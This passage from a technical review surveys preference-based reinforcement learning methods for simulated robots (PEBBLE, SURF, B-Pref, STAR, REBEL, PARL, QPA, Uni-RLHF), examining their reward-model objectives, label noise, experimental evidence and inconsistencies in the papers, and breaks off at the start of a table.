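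A Walker trained on the Control Suite's written reward earned the maximum score while walking on only one leg. Lee and colleagues used 200 human comparisons to train it to walk more naturally, on both legs. A scripted teacher that used the written reward would not have ranked a two-legged gait above the one-legged one. PEBBLE's high score on Walker with such a teacher is therefore good evidence that it recovered the reward, but not that the robot walked as a person would want.

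### Getting more from each answer

Even 2,500 comparisons is a lot to ask of a person just to teach a robot to open a window. In *SURF*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2022) added two techniques to PEBBLE that help it learn more from a small number of comparisons.

The first is pseudo-labelling. The replay buffer contains a vast number of clip pairs that no rater has seen. SURF uses the reward model to predict which clip a rater would prefer in some of these pairs, and treats a prediction as a real label if its probability exceeds 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the summed rewards of the two clips must then differ by more than $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ or $\ln 999 \approx 6.9$, respectively. SURF ignores closer pairs, where a wrong prediction is more likely. In each training step it draws four times as many unlabelled pairs as labelled ones, since many will fall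 below the threshold.

The other technique, temporal cropping, cuts a shorter stretch out of each clip and keeps the original label. The two stretches can start at different points but must be the same length, because the model compares sums of rewards. Cropping assumes that a rater who preferred one clip would also prefer a slightly shortened or shifted version of it. This is reasonable for steady walking but riskier when the preference depends on a single moment, such as the landing of a backflip, because the crop might cut out that moment.

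Pseudo-labels come from the reward model, so they contain no new information about what the rater wants. Training on them makes the model's predictions on unlabelled pairs more confident, which had already proved useful in image recognition. Combined with cropping, it also makes the model more consistent, because the model must predict the same preference for a cropped pair as it did for the full pair.

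With 400 scripted comparisons on the window task, SURF matched SAC trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE fell far short with the same number. Park and colleagues note that PEBBLE had needed 2,500 comparisons, about six times as many, to match SAC. SURF beat PEBBLE on all six Meta-World tasks they tried and matched SAC on four.

The SURF paper also reports tests on Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped with 100 or 1,000 comparisons, and describes these budgets as a few minutes of human time. That is right for 100 comparisons, but at the pace of the 2017 raters, 1,000 would take 50 to 83 minutes.

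On Walker with 100 comparisons, each technique helped on its own, and combining them worked best. The advantage over PEBBLE was largest with 50 or 100 comparisons and smaller with 200 or 400. A confidence threshold of 0.95, which is common in image recognition, was too low because a model reaches 95% confidence more easily with two possible answers than with many classes. Park and colleagues also tried distorting the observations instead of cropping the clips. Multiplying the observations by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 helped less than cropping, and adding random noise made the results worse.

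SURF also worked from camera images of 84 by 84 pixels. On Walker, it came close to the performance of an image-based algorithm that received the true reward, using 200 comparisons.

### Teachers that make mistakes

The tests of PEBBLE and SURF used a teacher that never erred, whereas 12.8% of the answers that Kompatscher and colleagues' experts gave about pairs contradicted the true reward. B-Pref, a benchmark published a few months after PEBBLE, provides scripted teachers with specific faults. Its general teacher prefers the first clip with probability

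$$P(1 \succ 2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(G_1-G_2)}}, \qquad G_i=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r_{i,t}.$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the true reward at step $t$ of clip $i$, $H$ is the length of the clip, and $\beta$ controls how consistently the teacher picks the better clip. As $\beta$ grows, the teacher becomes perfectly consistent, and at $\beta=0$ it answers at random. The discount $\gamma$ reduces the weight of the earlier steps. Each faulty teacher differs from the perfect one in a single setting:

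| Teacher | What it does | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with the larger total | $\beta\to\infty$, $\gamma=1$ |
| Random | Chooses by chance, with the better clip more likely | $\beta=1$ |
| Short-sighted | Gives most weight to the end of the clip | $\gamma=0.9$ |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time | error rate $\epsilon=0.1$ |
| Skipping | Discards a pair if both clips are poor | minimum total for the better clip |
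| Undecided | Calls two clips equal if their totals are close | minimum difference between totals |

The random and mistaken teachers err differently. If two clips are worth 30 and 25 points, the random teacher picks the better one 99.3% of the time, but if they are worth 30 and 29.9, it does so only 52.5% of the time. Its errors therefore fall mostly on close pairs, where they seem forgivable. The mistaken teacher gets obvious pairs wrong as often as close ones, like a person who presses the wrong key. The short-sighted teacher gives the last ten steps of a 50-step clip about 65% of the total weight.

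The thresholds for skipping a pair of clips and for calling a tie rise as the policy improves. Both equal a tenth of the current policy's average reward over the length of one clip. If the policy earns 500 points in a 1,000-step episode, it averages 25 per 50-step clip, so the threshold is 2.5. The skipping teacher discards a pair if neither clip earns 2.5 points, and the undecided teacher calls a tie if the clips' totals differ by less than 2.5.

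Lee and colleagues used these teachers to test PEBBLE and the PPO version of the 2017 method on Walker, Quadruped and two Meta-World arm tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. Scores on the Meta-World tasks are success rates, while scores on Walker and Quadruped are fractions of what the same learning algorithm achieved with the true reward. Both methods used the same pretraining and the same rule for choosing pairs, but PEBBLE did better in most cases, especially on the arm tasks.

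Both methods performed fairly well with the perfect, skipping and undecided teachers, which never prefer the worse clip, but often performed poorly with the random and mistaken teachers. B-Pref shows the size of these losses in plots and doesn't give a single summary figure. The results show that an algorithm that works well with perfect answers can fail when a tenth of the answers are wrong. This isn't an unusually harsh test, given the error rate of Kompatscher and colleagues' experts.

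On Quadruped, the skipping and undecided teachers led to better policies than the perfect one. A perfect teacher has to pick one clip even when two are almost equally good, which may make the reward model exaggerate tiny differences. If so, the "equal" and "can't tell" buttons given to human raters help training.

To reduce the effect of wrong answers, Lee and colleagues softened every label from 1 and 0 to 0.95 and 0.05, following Christiano and colleagues, who had allowed for random answers. This improved performance only marginally on Walker, in a test with 500 comparisons and a simulated rater that sometimes answered wrongly.

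The method of choosing pairs also affected the results. On Quadruped, picking uncertain pairs worked best, while picking pairs to cover as many different situations as possible did no better than picking at random. The uncertain pairs produced more ties from the undecided teacher, yet still led to higher returns. A drawback of this method is that it favors close pairs, on which the random teacher, and probably a person, is most likely to err. The timing of comparisons mattered less. In most tasks, asking for more of them early in training, as in the 2017 work, brought no large gain over an even schedule.

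### Raters who disagree

B-Pref's simulated teachers err in different ways, but each run uses only one of them. A project that hires many raters also has to handle disagreement between them. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2024) studies this problem on the Control Suite and Meta-World, using several scripted annotators with conflicting answers instead of human raters.

When labels conflict, the predicted rewards can swing widely from one update to the next, so the policy's training target keeps changing. The proposed method splits the reward model into an encoder, which turns each observation and action into a probability distribution over a small set of hidden variables, and a decoder, which turns a sample from this distribution into a reward. During training, a penalty pulls the encoder's distributions towards one fixed distribution. Such penalties normally have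 a small weight so that they don't outweigh the labels, but a large weight worked better here. It narrows the range of the rewards, which steadies them, and the policy depends on relative rewards anyway.

The method also uses distance from the fixed distribution to measure confidence. A model that has learned nothing about a situation returns the fixed distribution, so the method gives more weight to models whose output is further from it. This distance doesn't show whether what a model learned was right, so a model that has learned from a wrong label could get just as much weight. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* nevertheless reports consistent and significant improvements over existing methods when the annotators disagree.

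### STAR and very small budgets

More recent experiments again use perfect teachers, but ask them far fewer questions. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses two problems that worsen when labels are scarce. The reward model overfits the few labels it has, and the critic then overestimates the return of actions the robot has rarely tried.

The first problem follows from the loss function. With labels of exactly 1 and 0, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two clips' summed rewards grows, so training always pushes the gap wider. STAR replaces the labels with $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The loss is then smallest when

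$$R_1-R_2=\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

where the first clip is the preferred one. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ the best gap is 2.2, and for $\varepsilon=0.01$ it is 4.6. Beyond that point, a wider gap increases the loss.

The same kind of softening barely helped against B-Pref's mistaken teacher, but STAR uses it to stop the model from reading too much into a few correct answers. Its effect is opposite to that of SURF's pseudo-labels, which reward the model for widening gaps that already exceed 4.6. Bai and colleagues found that even $\varepsilon=0.01$ helped noticeably. Tasks with few labels called for larger values than tasks with thousands, as one would expect if the risk of overfitting shrinks as labels accumulate.

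STAR's second regulariser reduces overestimation by the critic. As in training on recordings, an ordinary critic can overrate actions the robot has never tried, and the error spreads to its estimates for earlier steps. STAR trains an additional, conservative critic whose estimates use only actions in the replay buffer, and it penalises the policy for straying far from the actions this critic rates highly. On Cheetah, SURF overestimated returns by 32% and STAR by 7%.

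Bai and colleagues tested the method with 100 comparisons each for Cheetah, pressing a button and opening a window, 200 for Walker, 1,000 for Quadruped, and 4,000 for sweeping an object into a hole. The scores below are averages over three tasks from each benchmark, as a fraction of SAC's score with the true reward. Meta-Reward-Net (MRN) is a 2022 method that also tunes the reward model to improve the critic.

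| Method | Control Suite | Meta-World | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 0.881 | 1.000 | 0.941 |
| MRN | 0.781 | 0.614 | 0.698 |
| PEBBLE | 0.704 | 0.358 | 0.531 |
| SURF | 0.550 | 0.309 | 0.430 |

STAR's average is 34.8% higher than MRN's. A method that matches SAC scores 1.000, even if it doesn't solve every task. Bai and colleagues also tested STAR with parts removed. The complete version opened the window in 65% of attempts, compared with 50% without the softened labels, 41.2% without the constraint on the policy, and 10% without either. On Cheetah, removing both reduced the return from 713.5 to 491.5.

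SURF scores below PEBBLE on both benchmarks in this table, although Park and colleagues had found it better on every Meta-World task they tried. The difference in budgets is an unconvincing explanation, since SURF's advantage on Walker had been largest when labels were scarcest. Even with a perfectly repeatable rater, different settings could have reversed the ranking, as could chance, since both teams averaged only five runs per task.

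Bai and colleagues also trained STAR on recorded behaviour, using labels that another team had collected from real people. They state an average gain of 29.7% over the best existing methods on the D4RL recordings, but their own results don't support that figure. STAR averaged 58.67 on the AntMaze tasks and 91.52 on the walking tasks, compared with 55.85 and 88.66 for the next-best method that learned from preferences, a lead of about 5% and 3%. On the robosuite arm tasks, STAR scored 77.0 and inverse preference learning scored 79.3.

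STAR's lead was much smaller with human labels, which might mean that its advantage depends partly on perfect answers. But the experiments with human labels also used fixed recordings and different rival methods, so they can't isolate the effect of the rater. The Uni-RLHF project ran a cleaner test by training the same algorithms on crowdworkers' labels and synthetic labels for the same recordings.

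## REBEL and the dependence of the reward on the current policy

PEBBLE, SURF and STAR all fit the reward model to answers the rater has already given, then train the policy with that model. But every change to the reward model changes the policy, and the new policy takes the robot into situations those answers may not cover. Suppose raters have compared clips of a stumbling Walker, and the reward model fitted to their answers gives high scores for leaning forward. The policy learns to lean further until the robot reaches postures no rater has seen, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. The next batch of comparisons can correct the scores, but by then the policy has trained on the unreliable ones for thousands of steps.

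Chakraborty, Bhaskar and colleagues (2023) argue in *REBEL* that fitting the reward model should account for this effect. They add a term to PEBBLE's reward-model objective, the return that the current policy earns under the learned reward. They call this term "agent preference", though it is not a preference in the ordinary sense. The first version of the paper justified the term only informally. In a January 2025 revision, Chakraborty, Singh and colleagues derived it mathematically and obtained the opposite sign.

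Gao and colleagues (2024) gave the name *REBEL* to an unrelated algorithm, and their title refers to "regressing relative rewards". Their algorithm takes a reward as given and trains the policy by least squares on the differences in reward between pairs of outputs. They tested it on language models and image generation, and they mostly analyse problems with a single decision instead of the thousand decisions in a robot's episode.

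### An optimisation inside another optimisation

*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) described the problem a few months before REBEL and illustrates it with a workshop. A designer decides where to put a workbench, and a robot arm then learns to carry parts to it. The designer wants the arm to use little energy, but can't tell how much it will use for a given position until it has learned to reach the bench there. This is a bilevel problem, in which the score of the outer choice, the bench's position, depends on the solution to an inner problem, the arm's learning.

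In preference learning, the outer choice is the reward model's weights, $\nu$, and the inner problem is to find the policy's weights, $\theta$. Let $V_\nu(\theta)$ be the expected discounted return of the policy under the learned reward $r_\nu$:

$$V_\nu(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_\nu(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The inner problem is to find the best policy for this reward, $\theta^*(\nu)=\arg\max_\theta V_\nu(\theta)$. The outer problem is

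$$\max_\nu\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta^*(\nu)}\big[\ell_\nu\big],$$

where $\ell_\nu$ is the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual answer. This is the familiar cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed. PEBBLE averages it over stored comparisons, whereas here the average runs over the clips that a policy trained on $r_\nu$ would produce. Changing $\nu$ therefore has two effects on the score. It changes the prediction for any given pair of clips, and it changes which pairs the rater sees.

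Maximising this score may not be desirable, because it measures how well the reward model predicts the rater's answers, regardless of how good the clips are. A pair whose answer the model correctly predicts with 99% confidence contributes −0.01, while a toss-up contributes −0.69. A policy that walks equally well every time produces mostly toss-ups. As written, the objective can therefore favour a reward that makes the robot walk unevenly, because the clips are then easier to tell apart.

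### Why the direct solution needs second derivatives

Improving $\nu$ step by step requires knowing how the best policy would change if the reward model changed slightly. At the best policy, small changes in $\theta$ no longer affect the return, so $\nabla_\theta V_\nu(\theta^*)=0$. This must stay true as $\nu$ changes, which gives

$$\nabla^2_{\nu\theta}V+\nabla_\nu\theta^*\,\nabla^2_\theta V=0,
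\qquad\text{so}\qquad
\nabla_\nu\theta^*=-\,\nabla^2_{\nu\theta}V\,\big(\nabla^2_\theta V\big)^{-1}.$$

The formula is easy to check when each level has one weight. Let $V_\nu(\theta)=\nu\theta-\theta^2/2$, which is largest at $\theta=\nu$, so the derivative of the best $\theta$ with respect to $\nu$ is 1. The formula gives the same value, $-1\times(1/{-1})=1$, because the mixed second derivative is 1 and the second derivative in $\theta$ is −1.

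The calculation is impractical for a policy network of realistic size. Chakraborty and colleagues point out in the revised REBEL paper that a network with three layers of 1,024 units has on the order of a million weights. The matrix $\nabla^2_\theta V$ then has about a million rows and columns. Each update of the reward model would require storing this matrix, which takes about four terabytes at four bytes per entry, and inverting it, which takes on the order of $10^{18}$ operations by standard methods.

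### The first-order version and its lower bound

The revised paper avoids this matrix by treating the policy as a second free variable and adding a constraint:

$$\max_{\nu,\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\ell_\nu\big]
\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_\nu(\theta)\ge V_\nu(\theta^*(\nu)).$$

No policy can do better than the best one, so the constraint holds only when $\theta$ is optimal, and the problem is the same as before. But its gradient takes much less computation. Changing $\nu$ affects the best return $V_\nu(\theta^*(\nu))$ directly through the reward and indirectly through the best policy. The indirect effect is zero to first order, since $\nabla_\theta V_\nu=0$ at the best policy. In the one-weight example, the best return is $\nu^2/2$, whose derivative is $\nu$. Differentiating $\nu\theta-\theta^2/2$ with respect to $\nu$ while holding $\theta$ fixed gives $\theta$, which equals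 $\nu$ at the optimum.

A standard way to handle such a constraint is to charge for violating it:

$$\max_{\nu,\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\ell_\nu\big]+\lambda\big(V_\nu(\theta)-V_\nu(\theta^*(\nu))\big).$$

The bracketed term is never positive. It measures how far the policy falls short of the best one, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for that shortfall.

Chakraborty and colleagues then assume that learned rewards are never negative. In that case $V_\nu(\theta)$ is at least zero, and deleting it can only lower the objective. What remains is a lower bound,

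$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\ell_\nu\big]-\lambda V_\nu(\theta^*(\nu)),$$

and they maximise that instead. In the final algorithm, the current policy stands in for the best policy $\theta^*(\nu)$, and the comparisons come from the stored answers, as in PEBBLE.

The deletion makes the penalty depend on the absolute level of the rewards. The bracket measured a shortfall, so adding a constant to every reward raised both returns equally and cancelled out. The penalty also now affects the reward model even when the policy is already optimal. In that case, the bracket and its gradient with respect to $\nu$ are both zero, but the lower bound still subtracts $\lambda$ times the whole return. That return is about 50 if rewards average 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.99.

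The problem is worse in the algorithm, which uses the current policy in place of the best one. The two returns in the bracket would then be identical and cancel, leaving no regularisation. REBEL's extra term exists only because the derivation dropped one of these returns. Dropping the other would have left $+\lambda V$, the term in the first version of the paper, but as an upper bound instead of a lower one.

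With stored answers, the average also no longer runs over the clips that the next policy will produce, which was the feature that motivated the two-level problem. The reward model is therefore fitted to the raters' answers just as in PEBBLE, and any protection against distribution shift has to come from the return term.

### Opposite signs in the two versions

Let $L$ be the average of $\ell_\nu$ over the stored comparisons and $V$ the return of the current policy under the learned reward. The two versions contain four different instructions for updating the reward model:

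| Where it appears | Instruction | Fit to the raters' answers | Current policy's return under the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, objective | Maximise $L+\lambda V$ | Improves | Rises |
| 2025, derivation | Maximise $L-\lambda V$ | Improves | Falls |
| 2025, final objective | Minimise $L+\lambda V$ | Worsens | Falls |
| 2025, pseudocode | Minimise $L-\lambda V$ | Worsens | Rises |

Together they cover every possible combination. The instructions that worsen the fit must be mistakes, since they would train the reward model to contradict the raters. Correctly converting the 2025 derivation to a minimisation gives $-L+\lambda V$, which lowers the current policy's return. But according to the explanation below the final objective, unchanged from 2023, the term leads to a reward under which the current policy earns a *higher* return. That matches only the plus sign. The pseudocode would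 also match this explanation if $L$ were a loss there, but the paper defines $L$ as a likelihood.

Neither version states which sign the experiments used, and there seems to be no public code or correction that would settle it. *VARP* (2025), a later method that reuses the term "agent preference", minimises $\lambda$ times the negative of the current policy's return, which raises the return as the 2023 objective does. This makes the plus sign more likely for REBEL as well, but not certain. The explanation in VARP is also puzzling, because the term is supposed to keep the reward model from giving large rewards to unsuccessful behaviour, but the formula raises the reward of whatever the policy is doing, successful or not.

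### What each sign does to the learned reward

Neither version of the REBEL paper works out the consequences of the sign, but a short calculation shows how different they are. Add 0.1 to the learned reward of every step. Comparisons of equally long clips can't detect this shift, but over a 1,000-step episode it raises the return of the current policy by

$$0.1\times\frac{1-0.99^{1000}}{1-0.99}\approx 10,$$

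with a discount factor of 0.99, the value in PARL's experiments. So the return term acts on exactly the part of the reward that comparisons leave free.

With the plus sign, each such shift improves the objective by $10\lambda$ without reducing accuracy. Training keeps raising the rewards until something stops it, such as a limit on the network's output. With the minus sign, the rewards fall towards zero, the minimum that the derivation assumes. Neither shift changes the ranking of policies on the Control Suite, where all episodes are equally long, so some of the term's effect is probably wasted. The term could do harm if it pushed the rewards to the limit of the network's output, where the differences between good and bad steps shrink.

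The term can affect behaviour only by acting unevenly, and it does act unevenly, because the return counts only situations that the current policy visits. Suppose the Walker now moves in a crouch and has never walked upright, and no comparison covers either gait. The reward model happens to give both 0.5 per step. The plus sign might raise the crouch to 0.6, which makes it worth about 10 more in discounted return, so the policy keeps crouching. The minus sign might lower it to 0.4, and walking upright becomes the more attractive option. (In a real network, raising the reward for one gait also affects similar ones, so the contrast would be less clean.)

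Both signs are defensible responses to distribution shift. The plus sign keeps the policy close to its current behaviour, which limits drift into postures that nobody has judged. With the minus sign, training favours the lowest reward that still explains the raters' answers, which guards against overrated behaviour. The two signs have opposite effects, so a good result with one is not evidence for the other.

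Chakraborty and colleagues' informal argument for the plus sign has a gap. They reason that if the current policy, which was optimal for the old reward, earns a high return under the new one, the two rewards cannot be very different. That doesn't follow, because doubling every positive reward also raises the return. Keeping the new reward close to the old one would require a penalty on the difference between them.

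The first version also gives an example from navigation. A designer wants a robot to reach a goal so far from its starting point that it would almost never receive a reward. Chakraborty and colleagues note that the robot would learn much more efficiently if the goal were closer. This is a sensible reason to consider what the policy can currently achieve, but also a reason for caution, because a robot that has learned to reach the closer goal has learned a task the designer didn't ask for.

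### What the experiments show

The first version of the paper tested REBEL on the Control Suite's Walker, using simulated raters that made some of the mistakes modeled in B-Pref. REBEL reached a return of about 900 out of a possible 1,000 and PEBBLE about 500, with SURF in between. Chakraborty and colleagues reported an improvement in sample efficiency of "up to 70%", meaning that REBEL needed less simulated experience to reach a similar return. The revised version drops this figure and adds Cheetah. REBEL had the highest average return on both Walker and Cheetah, over three runs per task.

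A score of 500 is surprisingly low for PEBBLE, which matched an algorithm trained on Walker's true reward when Lee and colleagues gave it 1,400 comparisons. The REBEL paper attributes the shortfall to PEBBLE not accounting for the current policy, but too few comparisons could also explain it. Both versions of the paper leave the settings to supplementary material. PEBBLE also fell well short of training on the true reward in the STAR experiments, which allowed fewer comparisons.

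The 2023 paper also varied the amount of feedback and the coefficient $\lambda$. More feedback helped, as expected, although the paper describes both the "low" and the "high" setting as feedback every 20 episodes. Lowering $\lambda$ improved the return only up to a point, since the method is PEBBLE at $\lambda=0$.

Small values of $\lambda$ may have worked better because of the scale of the return term. The average $\ell_\nu$ is −0.69 for a reward model that guesses and 0 for one that predicts every answer perfectly, so accuracy can add at most 0.69 over guessing. At $\lambda=0.1$, raising the reward by 0.1 along the current policy's path adds 1. The return term can then outweigh all of the raters' answers wherever the two conflict.

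The evidence for REBEL comes from two simulated bodies, with three runs each in the later version and no human raters. No independent team appears to have replicated it. Two more experiments would have made the results easier to interpret. Running the method with each sign would show whether the direction matters. Subtracting the average learned reward over the whole replay buffer from the reward in the return term would cancel the uniform shift and show whether the gain comes from treating the current policy's situations differently. Without these experiments, REBEL's higher scores on Walker and Cheetah don't confirm the theory behind it.

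### PARL and the full two-level method

PARL keeps the second derivatives that REBEL discards. Its algorithm takes several policy-gradient steps under the current reward, uses the resulting policy to approximate the best one, and then updates the reward model with the formula for $\nabla_\nu\theta^*$. The update therefore accounts for how a change in the reward affects both the predictions and the clips that the policy will produce.

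Chakraborty and colleagues prove that PARL's algorithm converges. After $T$ updates, the average squared gradient of the outer objective is at most proportional to $1/T$. The reward model therefore approaches a point where small changes no longer improve the objective, though this may not be the best reward. The proof assumes that each reward has a unique best policy, that the matrix of second derivatives is always invertible, and that the algorithm has exact gradients instead of estimates from a limited number of episodes. They also show that a simple softmax policy, which scores each action with a weighted sum of fixed features, can satisfy the conditions on the policy, but PARL's robot experiments use deep networks, which are much more complex.

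Those experiments covered the Walker, door-opening and button-pressing tasks, with five runs per task and the same kind of simulated raters as REBEL. PARL came close to the performance of training on the true reward with up to 63% fewer samples than PEBBLE or SURF. In the door task, the PARL policy opened the door after 500,000 steps, while the PEBBLE policy got stuck. Chakraborty and colleagues limited the number of cropped clips and pseudo-labels SURF could use. They considered this the fairer comparison because PARL used neither, but they acknowledged that SURF can do significantly better with more.

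According to an appendix, the team also used first-order approximations to run and replicate the experiments. This is understandable given the size of the matrix, but it makes the comparison with REBEL harder to interpret. If some of the results came from approximations without second derivatives, the experiments don't show how much the full calculation helps.

### Asking about what the robot does now

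A much simpler remedy is to change which clips the rater sees. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that PEBBLE draws its questions from the replay buffer, which contains behaviour the policy no longer produces. The rater may be comparing two clips of the robot falling over when it can already walk. The 2017 method largely avoided this because its policy learned only from fresh experience, so the problem is partly a side effect of the off-policy learning that made PEBBLE efficient.

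Hu and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a task in which a point should move straight to a goal inside a 10-by-10 square, moving up to one unit in each direction per step. Most of the clips that PEBBLE showed the rater came from outside the region that the current policy was visiting, whether PEBBLE chose pairs at random or by the reward models' disagreement. Answers about those clips may improve the reward model overall, but they do little to improve the policy's next steps. This would help explain why choosing pairs by disagreement had worked no better than random choice in several earlier experiments.

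Their method, query-policy alignment (QPA), picks clips at random from only the ten most recent episodes, and draws half of the policy's training steps from those episodes and half from the whole buffer. The critic therefore trains most on situations where the reward model is most accurate. Like SURF, QPA cuts many shorter pairs out of each labelled pair, but it needs only one reward model instead of three. Hu and colleagues implemented it by changing about 20 lines of existing code, and they published the code.

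The QPA experiments covered six locomotion tasks from the Control Suite and three Meta-World arm tasks, with five runs each and a perfect simulated rater. With the same number of comparisons, QPA clearly beat PEBBLE and SURF on all six locomotion tasks, and it also used feedback more efficiently on the arm tasks. When the changes were added to PEBBLE one at a time, recent clips helped by themselves, but the full gain required combining them with the new sampling of training steps. The extra cropped pairs usually helped.

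These experiments are stronger evidence than REBEL's for a connection between the reward model's data and the current policy. They cover more tasks, separate the effects of the components, and come with code. They don't show that QPA would beat REBEL or PARL, since Hu and colleagues compared it with neither.

QPA sometimes learned faster than an algorithm trained on the true reward. When the rater kept answering throughout training, it also reached a higher final score at making the Quadruped run. Hu and colleagues suggest, much as Christiano and colleagues had, that the learned reward gives credit for behaviour that helps later, so it gives the current policy more guidance on what to do next than the written reward does.

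Asking only about the policy's latest episodes could worsen the exploration problem that Freire and colleagues suspected, because it does nothing to bring back good situations that the policy has learned to avoid. Hu and colleagues tested a compromise in which 20% or 50% of the questions came from the whole buffer, and performance fell. They argue that old clips contain high-reward behaviour only by chance, so a limited number of questions is better used on the policy's current mistakes. But a reward model that is accurate mainly for behaviour close to the current policy's needs new answers whenever the policy changes. In some of the Quadruped tasks in the main experiments, QPA initially outperformed training on the true reward, but its progress stalled after the rater stopped answering.

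## Uni-RLHF and crowdsourced labels on recorded behaviour

A fair comparison of human and scripted labels has to use the same recordings, reward model and learning algorithm for both. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) did this on a large scale. About 100 paid crowdworkers compared clips of recorded behaviour, a scripted teacher did the same using the hidden reward, and three offline algorithms learned from each set of labels.

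The project also produced a web platform for collecting labels and a public library of those labels. Offline training makes such a library possible because everyone who downloads a D4RL recording gets the same clips. In online training, a rater judges one particular policy, whose behaviour no other run will reproduce. With offline training, though, researchers can't ask raters about the new policy's behaviour, so they can't correct the reward model if it is wrong about behaviour outside the recording.

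### Five kinds of feedback

Most of the work described so far used comparisons. The Uni-RLHF platform accepts these and four other kinds of feedback, each with its own storage format:

| Feedback | What the rater does | Stored label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks the better of two clips or calls a tie | (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5) | The first Walker gets further without stumbling |
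| Attribute | Compares two clips on each of several qualities | One such pair per quality | The first Walker is faster, but the second takes longer strides |
| Evaluation | Rates a single clip | A whole number from 0 to $n-1$ | Bad, average or good |
| Visual | Marks the objects that matter in an image | The corners of a box around each object | In a video game, the key and the monsters but not the ladders |
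| Keypoint | Marks the decisive moments in a clip | A list of time steps | The steps at which the agent picks up a key and opens a door |

Uni-RLHF trains the reward model on comparisons between clips, using the usual Bradley-Terry loss. A rater can mark one clip as only slightly better, which the platform stores as (0.75, 0.25), and the same loss works for these labels.

Attribute labels let a user request a moderate amount of an attribute. One network learns to rate each clip's strength on every attribute from 0 to 1. The user then sets target strengths, and the program compares two clips and chooses the one closer to the target. If the target is a speed of 0.5 and a torso height of 1.0, a clip with strengths of 0.9 and 0.9 is 0.41 away, and a clip with 0.5 and 0.7 is 0.30 away, so the program chooses the slower, lower walk. These comparisons then train a reward model that takes the target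 as an extra input.

For ratings, Yuan and colleagues adopt a method called rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL). It scales the predicted return of a clip to a number $\tilde R$ between 0 and 1 and divides that range into one band per rating, with boundaries $\bar R_i$ and $\bar R_{i+1}$. The Uni-RLHF paper makes the probability of rating $i$ proportional to

$$e^{(\tilde R-\bar R_i)(\tilde R-\bar R_{i+1})}.$$

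The exponent lacks a minus sign. With three equal bands and a clip at 0.5, the exponent is −0.028 for "average" and 0.083 for the other two, so "average" is the least likely rating. With the minus sign, "average" gets 36% and the others 32% each. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) replaces this loss with one based on squared errors in ranking, and compares the two on recordings of Reacher, the double pendulum and HalfCheetah.

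Visual and keypoint labels train a network that gives the policy additional input instead of a reward. For visual labels, this input is a map of the important parts of the image. An object detector first draws boxes around objects, so the rater only has to remove the irrelevant ones. For keypoints, the input is a prediction of the nearest decisive state, which serves as an intermediate goal. On two maze tasks, keypoints raised the score from 59.5 to 131.7 and from 97.1 to 150.6, although the standard deviations over three runs each were between 25 and 60. The paper reports no experiments with ratings or visual labels.

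*RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar platform, designed mainly for studying the people who give the feedback. It too accepts ratings, comparisons and highlighted parts of an image. It also accepts full demonstrations and corrections, in which a person replaces a poor action with a better one. Detailed logs would let researchers measure how a person's reliability varies with the kind of feedback, the task and the stage of training. Metz and colleagues propose using such measurements to estimate $\beta$, the consistency parameter that was set by hand for B-Pref's simulated teachers. They had not yet run a large user study when they presented the system.

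### Choosing the clips

The platform has four ways of choosing which clips to show a rater. It can draw clips at random or pick the pairs on which several reward models disagree most. During online training, it can favour recent behaviour, which Hu and colleagues proposed as a remedy for questions about outdated clips. Researchers can also program their own criterion.

Yuan and colleagues compared methods of choosing pairs by collecting 100 new crowd labels with each. For the disagreement method, they first collected labels for 20 random pairs, then for two rounds of 40. The pairs came from Hopper's "medium-replay" dataset, the stored experience of a policy trained to a medium level. Choosing pairs at random led to a score of 42.8, choosing those with the most uncertain predicted answer led to 44.5, and choosing by disagreement led to 63.3.

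The paper reports a similar gain on an AntMaze recording, but that result is doubtful. Two of the three AntMaze scores, along with their standard deviations, are identical to scores elsewhere in the paper for reward models trained on the full set of labels. One of those earlier-reported scores came from a different learning algorithm. The remaining evidence for choosing by disagreement is one recording and three runs.

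The platform also supports online training, in which raters can answer while the policy keeps learning. Yuan and colleagues used PEBBLE's procedure to teach a Walker to do repeated front flips with 200 answers. The program queued 20 random pairs every 10,000 steps and updated the reward model after every 50 answers.

### A hundred workers and 58,000 comparisons

The crowdworkers were aged 18 to 45, came from many professions, and had no experience of robotics or reinforcement learning. For each task, they read a description and a list of rules, and studied five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. Those who labelled Atari games also had to play the game for at least ten minutes.

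During collection, the researchers included questions they had already answered themselves and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. They also checked incoming answers for common misunderstandings and improved the task descriptions.

Uni-RLHF tested its labelling instructions and filters on a task in which a simulated car turns left at a junction. Experts labelled 300 clips, and crowdworkers labelled clips from the same task. Agreement with the experts was lowest when the crowdworkers had only the task description. It rose when they also saw examples, and reached 98% with the filters. Part of the last increase is automatic, since removing labels for disagreeing with experts raises agreement with experts. The driving rules also leave little to judgement. A car that reaches the finish beats one that doesn't, a car that crashes loses, and otherwise the faster car wins. The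 paper gives no agreement figure for the walking robots, where raters have to decide whether a gait looks normal.

Yuan and colleagues describe the size of the dataset as more than 15 million steps across 30 tasks. (The project page for *Uni-RLHF* (2024) says 32 tasks, perhaps counting the two mazes with keypoint labels.) The number of answers is much smaller. They collected 2,000 comparisons for each of 29 tasks, which makes 58,000, and 4,000 attribute queries for a Walker. Every query shows two clips, so the steps add up as follows:

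| Recordings | Queries | Steps per clip | Total steps |
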